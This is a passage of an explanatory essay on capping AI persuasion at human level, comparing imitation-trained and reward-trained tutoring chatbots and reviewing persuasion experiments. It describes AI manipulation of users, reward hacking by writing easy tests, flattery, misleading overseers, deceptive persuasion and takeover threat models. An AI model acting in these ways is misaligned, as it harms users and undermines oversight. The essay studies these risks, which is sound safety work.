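# Human-level limits on AI influence as a safety feature and a competitive cost

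## What would it mean to limit an AI's influence to human level?

Companies sell large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a conversation, as tutors, companions, counsellors and shopping assistants. In all of these roles, the model influences people, meaning it changes what they believe, want or do. Some AI safety researchers worry that these models could become much better at influencing people than humans are. One possible safeguard is a human-level limit, which would keep an AI's ability to influence people at or below that of skilled humans. The simplest way to impose this limit is to train the model only to copy people, in the hope that it cannot influence others more than the people it copies can. But a developer who accepts the limit may lose customers to competitors who don't.

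### Two revision coaches

Suppose two companies sell chatbots, built from the same language model, that help teenagers revise for a mathematics exam. One company collects transcripts of expert tutors at work and trains its chatbot, the copying coach, to write what those tutors wrote. The other lets its chatbot, the rewarded coach, talk to students, measures what happens afterwards, and adjusts the model so that replies with good measurements become more common. The rewarded coach's behaviour depends heavily on what the company measures, which might be return visits or exam scores.

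The copying coach is a product of imitation training, which means training a model to reproduce what human demonstrators said or did, with no reward for what happens afterwards. For language models the usual form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to

minimize the average of −log p(expert's reply | conversation).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the reply the expert wrote. The penalty is 0 if the model is certain of that reply, about 0.7 if p is one half, and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The average penalty falls only as the model gets better at predicting what the experts wrote.

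The rewarded coach comes from outcome optimization, which means training or selecting a model's outputs by a measured effect. The goal is to

maximize the expected value of m(conversation, model's reply),

where m is the effect the company measures. Measurements are often slow or expensive, so developers commonly train a second model, a reward model, to predict them.

The two objectives draw on different information. Imitation training needs the conversation and the expert's reply, and nothing else. If the student in the transcript later failed the exam, the penalty is exactly the same as if she had passed. Outcome optimization needs no expert at all, only the model's own replies and some reading of their effect. A reply that no tutor has ever written can come out on top, and training will then make it more likely. (The line blurs if the first company keeps only the transcripts of tutors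 whose students passed, since results have then entered by way of the selection.)

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, built something close to both coaches from one small open model. They fine-tuned one version on human tutors' lines from a set of mathematics dialogues. They trained a second to prefer replies that scored well on an equal mix of the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be right and a teaching rubric that GPT-4o applied. The predicted chance of a right answer averaged 0.45 after the human tutors' own replies, 0.47 after the first version's, and 0.65 after the second's.

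These numbers are limited evidence, because a model played the students and the same predictor supplied both the training signal and the final score. It is also unclear how expert the "experts" were. Scarlatos and colleagues describe the tutors as crowd workers playing the role, while *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes the tutors in the same dataset as real teachers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues went further towards the rewarded coach by training a tutor with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on the tutor's own conversations throughout. Earlier work had mostly relied on dialogues collected beforehand.

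### Myopic training, and the long-term good it gives up

Much of the worry about the rewarded coach has to do with time. Say the company counts return visits over a whole term. A message in the first week that makes a student doubt her own notes may annoy her that day and bring her back every day in the weeks after. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds these rewards together:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

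where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The later visits therefore speak for the first message, and training reinforces it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar toy case, in which a recommender can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. The recommender loses 100 points for the first one, because Bob initially objects to it, and gains 100 for each later one, because by then he has changed and likes them. Its total is negative after one step but positive from the third step on, so a system that maximizes Bob's ratings over a long enough period will change him into someone who likes conspiracy theories.

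Myopic training rewards each action by its immediate evaluation and ignores later effects, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. As AXRP (2025), an interview podcast on AI safety research, explains, training then no longer passes future rewards back to the current action, so nothing reinforces laying the groundwork for a later payoff. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but under MONA's method, which combines myopic training with an overseer's judgement of how useful each action looks for the future, the incentive covers only the present step.

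They also tested it in three set-ups. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so easy that bad code passed them, but the myopic version, with the same rewards, did not. None of the set-ups involved changing a person's mind, so the support on influence comes more from the theorem than from the experiments.

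The theorem does not cover many of the risks. Flattery is rewarded immediately, so a myopic coach can still learn it. The same is true of clickbait, as Carroll and colleagues point out. The system might also mislead the human overseer who gives approval. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, not that the model will never carry one out.

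A short horizon creates a worse problem for a tutor because it rules out any influence that takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues give two examples of such influence, teaching somebody a complex concept and manipulating their preferences. They add that good influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A tutor who withholds an answer on Tuesday frustrates the student that day but helps them do better on the exam in May. A tutor rewarded only for the student's rating on Tuesday will tend to give the answer.

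One proposed way out of this is to train the coach to copy an expert tutor. The tutor has already done the planning, so the coach can learn her refusal from the transcript without ever being trained on the exam result in May. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls a model myopic if it determines its output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain arrangement of humans would answer, and non-myopic if it determines its output by the consequences. By that definition, a coach that copies a tutor could help a student over months and still be myopic, because the foresight came from the tutor.

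An AI trained to imitate an expert also picks up the expert's faults. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) gives the example of a car-driving system that learns from a careless driver. Similarly, an AI that imitates a tutor who makes students feel guilty for missing a session would learn to do the same.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest of these terms, and it needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person if it changes the likely course of that person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, compared with the AI doing nothing. By this definition, an AI coach influences a student when it teaches her the quadratic formula, and also when it teaches her that she is hopeless without its help.

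Persuasion is influence through messages meant to change someone's mind. An AI coach that tells a student to revise trigonometry because it carries a fifth of the marks is persuading her, which is fine if the figure is right. A counter showing how many days in a row she has logged in also changes what she does, but without any argument.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. The coach would be manipulating the student if it falsely told her that the rest of her class had finished the syllabus. It is harder to say whether the day counter is manipulative, and people will disagree. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to expect such disagreements to last. When they change the story in the Bob example but keep the mathematics fixed, the same influence begins to look desirable.

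A human-level limit is a limit on power, so it does not follow this boundary. A copying coach that stays within the limit could still pressure a student as well as a pushy human tutor can. The limit helps safety because that much pressure is tolerable, since people have long experience of manipulation by other people. But the coach would also explain fractions no better than good human tutors do, which is a commercial problem.

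### Where the limit can sit

"Human level" means different things depending on what the developer holds down.

A limit on the source of the training data restricts the model to copying people. If it works, the coach has no techniques that its demonstrators lacked, but the limit doesn't reduce how much contact the coach has with people. A human tutor sees a handful of pupils in an evening, while the coach can talk to a million of them, at any hour, for months. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, treats this as a central point. Persuasion today is limited by a shortage of personal interaction time, and friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than brief messages from strangers. An AI with ordinary human skill could therefore have a very large effect simply because people spend a lot of time with it.

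A limit on speed and length caps throughput, meaning how much text and how many factual claims a persuader delivers in a given time. A developer might hold the coach to the pace of a person typing, so that it cannot present a doubtful student with forty claims in a minute. Outsiders could check this fairly easily. But the rewarded coach could obey the limit and still learn, slowly, which sentences bring students back. A cap on hours per user would complement the limit.

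A policy threshold applies to the finished system. A developer or regulator measures how much the system changes people, compares the result with what skilled humans achieve, and holds back anything above that level. This can be used with any training method, but someone has to design the test. *Risks from AI persuasion* sketches a few that could serve as a start. In the most demanding, a person who knows the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, and has an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days afterwards. In a milder one, a person spends some months with an AI companion, and there is an even chance that it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Whoever runs the companion controls which opinions it conveys. The essay counts this among the dangers even though the influence is roughly human-level.

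One system can pass on one of these readings and fail on another. The copying coach satisfies the data limit by construction. Whether it would stay under a policy threshold depends on whether the test lasts ten minutes or a school year. (Some designs relax the data limit and allow training to depart from human behaviour by a fixed numerical amount.)

### What a developer gives up

The competitiveness cost of a safety limit is the users, revenue or performance that a developer gives up by accepting it when rivals do not. Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system does the jobs people want done. He cared about competitiveness because a safe proposal that nobody can use helps about as little as doing nothing.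 He had far more powerful systems in mind than a revision coach, but the distinction applies well enough to ordinary products.

The copying coach may well be at no disadvantage in training. Fine-tuning on transcripts is simple, though Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that few high-quality tutoring datasets exist, and trial and error with real people is expensive. The cost of feedback also varies greatly with the measure. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that 100 million dollars, at 20 dollars an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. The company already logs return visits, but exam scores arrive only once or twice a year and have many causes besides the coach.

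Whether a rival performs better than the copying coach depends on whether performance means engagement or measured results. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured in minutes, messages or return visits. Measured results are what the product was supposed to bring about, such as a better exam score or fewer symptoms of depression. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutoring system called Ruffle&Riley that raised engagement but gave students no significant short-term learning advantage over reading. It also reports a five-month trial in a high school where an AI system that adapted the order of practice problems beat a fixed order on the final exam, which students sat without help. A rival could therefore beat the copying coach on return visits and lose to it on exam scores, or the reverse. A rival that wins only on return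 visits is a threat to the copying coach where teenagers choose their own apps, and probably less of one where a school looks at grades before it renews a contract.

Evidence on results is much scarcer than evidence on use. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in human students directly, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material. Most of the field relies on indirect measures, which can improve even when learning doesn't. In one dialogue from Scarlatos and colleagues, a student miscalculates the profit from selling strawberries. The human tutor tells her to remember the cost and try again, and the predicted chance that her next answer is correct is 0.33. When the outcome-trained model instead asks her what 50 dollars divided by 2 is, the predicted chance is 0.84. Breaking a problem into smaller steps is often good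 teaching, but it is also the easiest way to get a right answer, and a score based only on the student's next response can't distinguish the two.

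## Why would copying people keep an AI from manipulating better than people?

A company that keeps an AI coach that copies people, despite fewer return visits or weaker exam results, is giving up performance for safety, so it matters what safety copying provides. There are two arguments that a copy will not manipulate better than people do. They rest on different premises and fail in different circumstances, though they are easy to mistake for a single argument.

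### The incentive argument and the ceiling argument

The incentive argument concerns what training encourages:

1. Imitation training scores the model only on how well it predicts the demonstrators' replies. The listener's reaction never enters the score.
2. A model picks up a manipulative technique only from examples that contain it or from a score that rewards it.
3. Nobody selects the finished model's replies by their effects.

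It follows that nothing pushes the model towards manipulation its demonstrators did not use.

The ceiling argument concerns what a copy is able to do:

1. The model's replies closely match what its demonstrators would say in the conversations it actually has.
2. The same words have about the same effect whether a person or a model sends them.
3. The demonstrators are no better at influencing people than skilled humans in general.

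It follows that the model cannot influence people much better than skilled humans can.

Each row of the table breaks one of these six premises.

| What goes wrong | Incentive argument | Ceiling argument |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains only on transcripts of students who came back | Fails, because return visits now shape the data | Survives, at the level of the tutors who were best at bringing students back |
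| The model invents a technique that no example contained and no score rewarded | Fails | Survives as long as the model rarely strays from what tutors would write |
| The company drafts several replies and sends the one most likely to bring the student back | Fails | Weakens, because selection favours the most effective human-like reply |
| The model copies badly | Survives, because nothing aims the errors at the student | Fails |
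| Students trust a machine more than a person | Survives | Fails, because human words now have more than human effect |
| The demonstrators include exceptional manipulators | Survives, but rules out only what they never did | Holds only at their level |

Having both arguments helps most when the copy is bad. If a coach trained to copy tutors writes something no tutor would, it is no longer held to a human level. But its training didn't reward influencing students, so the error is more likely to be nonsense than a clever way of exploiting a teenager. The rewarded coach has neither protection, because the company scores it by its effects and its replies aren't copied from tutors.

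Most commercial chatbots are trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The two arguments apply in full only to a model trained only by imitation.

### Human restraint or human weakness

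Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to an AI that takes total control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitator of any person, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

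The same reasoning applies to manipulation, but a copy has to be much more accurate to rule out manipulation slightly above the human level than to rule out extreme manipulation. No tutor has ever talked every one of her students into giving up their friends, so a coach that did would clearly be a bad copy. But if the tutor manipulates students in 1% of conversations and the coach does so in 1.5%, reliably detecting the difference would take several thousand conversations from each.

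A commenter called Matthew, replying to an earlier version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum (Grilo, 2024), agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the argument for its safety was weak. He wrote that humans have never controlled humanity because none of them could, which is no evidence of what they would do if they had the power. He expected AIs that imitate people to be safe because imitation is unlikely to make them very powerful.

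Another participant answered that few people want that much power. Someone who receives 10 million dollars will usually invest it quietly rather than take great risks to reach 10 trillion, and an AI that imitates people well would do the same. Matthew agreed that most people would avoid the risks, but not that few want the power. He said he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they were able to get it and spend it.

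Matthew seems to have the stronger argument about influence. Many people try to manipulate others, but the difficulty and the time it takes usually stop them. A tutor may refrain from exploiting her pupils' trust because she is decent, or because she would gain little from exploiting thirty teenagers. Her transcripts look the same in both cases. However, an AI that copies her may talk to a million students, and no transcript records what she would do in that position. The ceiling argument depends on her limited ability to manipulate people, not on her decency. But Matthew also warned that countless proposals could make an AI safe by making it weak, and relying on weakness alone seemed unsound to him in the long run.

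### Whose ability sets the ceiling?

The ceiling argument is simplest with one demonstrator, but real training data comes from many. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes that case. Suppose three tutors handle the same kinds of student and persuade 20%, 30% and 40% of them to revise. A model that reproduces the mixture faithfully behaves like each tutor a third of the time, so it persuades 30%. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a faithful copy can't outperform the best demonstrator.

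The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any given input. It also assumes that the model samples its replies in the proportions it has learned, but developers routinely lower a setting called temperature, which makes the model pick its most probable reply more often. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, which cancels mistakes that only a few of them make.

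Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games from an online chess site, using only games between players below a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, where a weak player would have blundered.

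A persuader could gain in the same way if tutors lose students through scattered mistakes, such as a badly timed joke. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising and describes two other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators, skill selection and skill generalization. It is unclear how much of this applies to persuasion, which has no agreed best move. The vote also affects which manipulative tactics the coach uses. At low temperature, the coach would mostly drop a form of guilt-tripping that only a few tutors use, but one that most tutors use would become its standard reply.

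Prompts can also raise the limit on a model's ability. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts text in general rather than copying a particular group of people. A user steers it by writing the start of a document, which the model then continues. *Interactions with other approaches* (2023), a post based on the paper, argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people it copies. Prediction can exceed it, because the prompt may describe somebody more able than anyone in the training data. For example, a company could ask for a lesson by the most inspiring tutor of the next century.

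Even so, the model cannot exceed what some conceivable human or group of humans could do. If the user asks for more than that, a human is no longer a plausible author, so the model predicts what an AI would write and the safety that came from predicting humans is lost. Hubinger and colleagues count the higher ceiling as an advantage because they want help with difficult research. It is less welcome for influence, because a limit set by the most persuasive person who could exist is much less reassuring than one set by a good mathematics tutor.

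### A bound for one conversation

"Closely match" can be made exact with total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. Let the events be things that can happen in a whole conversation with a given student, and let the distance between the expert and the copy be at most d. Then

copy's manipulation rate ≤ expert's manipulation rate + d.

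"This conversation contains manipulation" is an event, and the expert's and the copy's probabilities of any event differ by at most d. If the expert manipulates in 1% of conversations and d = 0.02, the copy does so in at most 3%. The bound holds for every definition of manipulation, so nobody has to agree on one first. The expert's and the copy's averages on any score between 0 and 1, such as how far a student's opinion moves, also differ by at most d, which quantifies the ceiling argument.

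The bound is weak when the expert rarely manipulates, because it adds d to the expert's rate however low that rate is. If the expert manipulates in one conversation in 10,000 and d = 0.02, the bound allows the copy to manipulate in up to 2.01% of conversations, about 200 times as often.

It is also difficult to show that d is small. The average −log p penalty has a floor, which depends on how unpredictable the tutors are. The model's excess over that floor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

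d ≤ √(KL / 2).

To guarantee d = 0.02 this way, the excess must be at most 0.0008 over a whole conversation. Nobody knows the floor for human tutors nearly that precisely, so a developer can't calculate the excess from the training results.

Hubinger and colleagues point out a related gap. The penalty measures whether the model gives high probability to what humans say, but not whether humans would say everything the model produces. If a model puts a thousandth of its probability on conversations no tutor would ever have, its penalty rises by only about 0.001, but it would produce roughly a thousand such conversations in every million.

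### How errors compound

The copy is more likely to depart from what the tutor would have said at some point in a longer conversation. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of departing, about 2% of conversations with 20 replies will contain a departure, compared with about 18% of those with 200.

The consequences can grow faster than that. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed that ordinary prediction assumes the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, and that an imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. If the coach makes an odd remark, the student's reply will be unlike anything in the tutors' transcripts, and the coach is then more likely to go wrong again.

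*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the imitator picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, its total loss is at most of the order of

min(H, εH²).

The square comes from the worst case, in which the imitator never recovers from its first mistake. If that mistake comes at step t, it spoils all H − t + 1 steps from t onward. With ε = 0.001, a conversation of 20 replies has about 0.2 spoiled replies on average and one of 200 has about 19, or roughly ninety times as many. A spoiled reply need not be manipulative, and by the incentive argument most would not be, but the bound on manipulation no longer protects the student after the coach's first mistake.

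Ross and Bagnell proposed training a learner over repeated episodes in which an expert gradually hands over control, so that the expert can show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. They demonstrated the method on a racing game and Mario Bros. A tutoring company using it would have to pay tutors to sit in on the coach's conversations.

Later theory is more encouraging. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the −log p penalty and bounded the error over a whole sequence of actions at once. They showed that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations if the total score stays within a fixed range, one of the possible models matches the expert, and the set of models is not too complex. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse as the tasks got longer. The results for generating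 text were similar but less clear.

Whether the coach meets the condition depends on what the company counts. Counting conversations that contain any manipulation meets it, because each conversation scores 0 or 1 however long it is. If the company counts every manipulative reply, the possible total grows with the conversation's length. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is then unavoidable in general for experts whose behaviour varies from one occasion to the next, as a tutor's does, although it can shrink to linear growth when mistakes are recoverable. The theory also assumes that the demonstrations are as long as the tasks the imitator will face, so transcripts of single lessons would not qualify for a coach that remembers a student for a year.

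### Objections

A copy picks up its tutor's faults, including manipulation. If the tutor manipulates in 10% of conversations, the bound allows the copy to do so in 12%. One response is to choose carefully whom to copy. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion about whether human imitations could keep dangerous AI in check, suggests recording a group of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

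Participants in that discussion worried that humans, and therefore their imitations, might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A tutor who is scrupulous in ordinary lessons has probably never had a pupil write to her in despair at three in the morning, but some students will write to the coach in that state. A developer therefore has to choose the situations as carefully as the people, and record good tutors handling the conversations in which a student is easiest to exploit.

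**A model that imitates people may learn to plan.** Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible model that learns to imitate them should end up approximating the planning process. The approximation won't be exact, and the errors could matter a great deal. For instance, a person might plan over a limited period while the model learns to plan without a time limit. In the coach's case, the tutor wants her pupil to keep working until the exam in May, but the model learns to keep the pupil working indefinitely. That goal would give the model a reason to make the pupil dependent on it, even though no tutor did this and no score rewarded doing so.

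Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to fit all of its data. Humans never plan with unlimited thoroughness, so a model that did would predict them badly. A model that planned like a human in most situations but without limit in a few would be a strangely complicated explanation of the data. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called a similar reply from Cohen a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. He wrote that neural networks often seem to learn a general idea before its exceptions, so there might be a dangerous period in training when the model has learned to plan but not yet to plan like a human. Krueger had also allowed from the start that errors in copying might be fairly harmless.

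Much therefore depends on whether the transcripts can be used to distinguish the wrong planner from a real tutor. A planner aimed at taking over the world is easy to tell apart from a tutor, but one aimed at keeping a pupil for another term is not. If every transcript ends before the exam in May, a planner that looks ahead only to the exam and one that looks ahead indefinitely fit the data equally well. Transcripts in which a tutor tells a pupil that she no longer needs lessons would distinguish the two.

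Hubinger and colleagues identify another way a model could influence people without being rewarded for it. A model that learns from past text has never affected that text, so training gives it no incentive either to account for its own effect on the world or to ignore it. Their example is a model that forecasts a fall in the stock market and is right because investors read the forecast and sell. An AI coach that tells a student she will probably fail could likewise help cause her failure.

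**Society's defences against manipulation suit human persuaders in human numbers.** The online post *Just Imitate Humans?* lists the speed and number of imitations as reasons for optimism. Another post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, describes a faithful simulation of a human researcher as effectively superhuman once it runs fast enough. A faithful simulation of a salesman would also be effectively superhuman if it ran fast enough.

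Copying people limits an AI's ability to manipulate partly by keeping its techniques familiar, so parents and teachers can still recognise a guilt trip from a machine. But the limited time human persuaders have also protects people from persuasion, and a machine removes that protection.

The bound applies to each conversation separately, so it doesn't limit the total number of manipulative conversations. A tutor who has 1,000 conversations a year and manipulates in 1% of them does so ten times a year. An AI coach that has a million conversations a day and stays within the 3% bound could do so 30,000 times a day. Every copy of the coach would also have the same faults, whereas human tutors have different ones, so a pupil can get a second opinion from another tutor. But a company that finds a fault in the coach can correct every copy at once.

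## Does the human limit hold for today's language models?

The limit on a single conversation applies to a model trained only to copy people. Companies also train today's assistants in other ways, and these assistants already persuade better than human experts in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, reporting four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations in total.

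### Human experts against AI

In the first three experiments, online participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

In the first two experiments the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with the control conversation. Across all three, it beat every group of human persuaders:

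- ordinary members of the public, by 8.2 points
- winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, by 5.6 points
- world championship debaters, by 4.6 points
- professional fundraising canvassers, by 5.9 points

The debaters' figure pools several experiments, and within their own experiment the gap was 6.0. The debaters had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI, and people within a group differed little (the standard deviation was about 0.7 points where the researchers could estimate it). A developer looking for a uniquely persuasive demonstrator in such a group would probably not find one.

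The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still finished 4.1 points behind.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

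Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters a great deal for a companion or tutor that someone talks to every day.

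"Human level" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. The persuaders were strangers typing live to paid volunteers, and they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A friend, a family doctor or an experienced salesperson might do better, and so might the same people face to face.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

Why did the AI win? The second experiment included a version of the AI that the researchers held to human throughput. They set it up as follows:

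1. They took the average length and speed of the debaters' messages in the first experiment, which gave targets of 51 words and 92 seconds.
2. They held back each AI reply for a random delay centred on the target.
3. They asked the models to write messages of about the target length. The models complied only loosely, and some kept overshooting.
4. Each day they therefore reset the requested length, so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right.

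The rule for the fourth step was

new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point, the new target is (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. The match therefore holds on average, while single messages could still run long.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Points behind the unconstrained AI |
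|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

At human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had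 lied or made things up.

The evidence that throughput affects persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers assigned the constraint at random, so it caused the 4.2-point drop. But it changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Slow, short messages may also give people more time to think of counterarguments, which would lower persuasion even if the missing facts made no difference.

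A cap on throughput brought a frontier assistant down to the level of human experts without any change to its training, which is encouraging for a safety limit, though how to build a cap into a product is a separate design question. Lifting the cap added about 4.2 points per conversation, or roughly 30% of the AI's average effect, so a company that accepted the cap would give up that much persuasive power relative to a rival that refused it. The cap's effect on donations is unknown because the fundraising experiment had no constrained version.

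The cap leaves the AI at the level of coached champions, which is well above the ordinary members of the public, by about 4 points when the figures above are combined. A rule meant to hold an assistant to an average person's influence would have to be tighter.

Imitation training alone would impose part of this cap. A model that copies debaters' messages learns to write messages about as long as theirs, but not to take 95 seconds over each one. The experiment slowed the AI and shortened its messages at the same time, so it doesn't show how persuasive a model would be if it sent 54-word messages without the delay.

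### Persuading people of true and false answers

A human-level limit matters most where an assistant is arguing for something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested truthful and deceptive persuasion separately in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. During the quiz, a persuader tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who was paid for succeeding.

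People chose the answer Claude argued for more often than the answer human persuaders argued for, whether that answer was right or wrong. When it was right, they chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with human persuaders. When it was wrong, they chose it 45.7% and 35.4% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered that to 55.1%, and those of human persuaders lowered it to 62.4%.

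The advantage was larger for deception, partly because truthful persuaders had little room to improve on each other. Not every model had this advantage. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did no better than people overall or when it argued for the truth, and beat them only when it argued for a wrong answer (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

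Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

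This gives some reason to hope that people can learn to resist a deceptive assistant. But participants may already know the answer to a trivia question. In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, so they had little to learn from.

The two groups also disagree about why AI persuades so well. Liu and colleagues found that Claude wrote about five times as many words as people did, but word count no longer clearly explained its advantage once they accounted for other features of its language. Its use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" still did. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern and found that their AI systems used fewer such words than people did. DeepSeek wrote over three times as much as the human persuaders and used extreme words even more often than Claude, yet it gained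 no overall advantage, which neither explanation easily accounts for. Volume may matter more in a policy argument, where there are many relevant facts to bring up, than in a choice between two quiz answers.

### These assistants are not pure copies

The models that beat the debaters and canvassers were commercial assistants, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their training included reinforcement learning as well as imitation, which Cohen and colleagues say is true of all the leading language models. Their instructions also drew on measured results. In the first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to rely on information because earlier research had found that this strategy changed opinions most.

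Their results therefore refute the idea that a human limit holds for current assistants, but they do not test the argument about imitation. A model trained only on human conversations might have lost to the debaters. Training aimed directly at persuasion can make a difference, since Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive in simulated tests.

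However, the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, and its speed does not come from reward training. A model trained only to copy people would write just as fast. It might also write 294 words at a time if it copied newspaper columnists, but it would not if it copied people texting each other.

A direct test would be to train a model on the debaters' transcripts, without any reward, and test it against the debaters. Outsiders can't easily do this because the UK AI Security Institute does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts. One reason is that transcripts labelled with their effect on opinions could be used to train more persuasive models.

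### A model tuned on winning arguments

The nearest thing to a field test of copying is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without telling its users. In the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes how the researchers posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 and counted the deltas.

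The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received a guess at the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's earlier posts. In the third condition, GPT-4o wrote the reply after fine-tuning on comments that had won deltas. Only this condition resembles imitation training.

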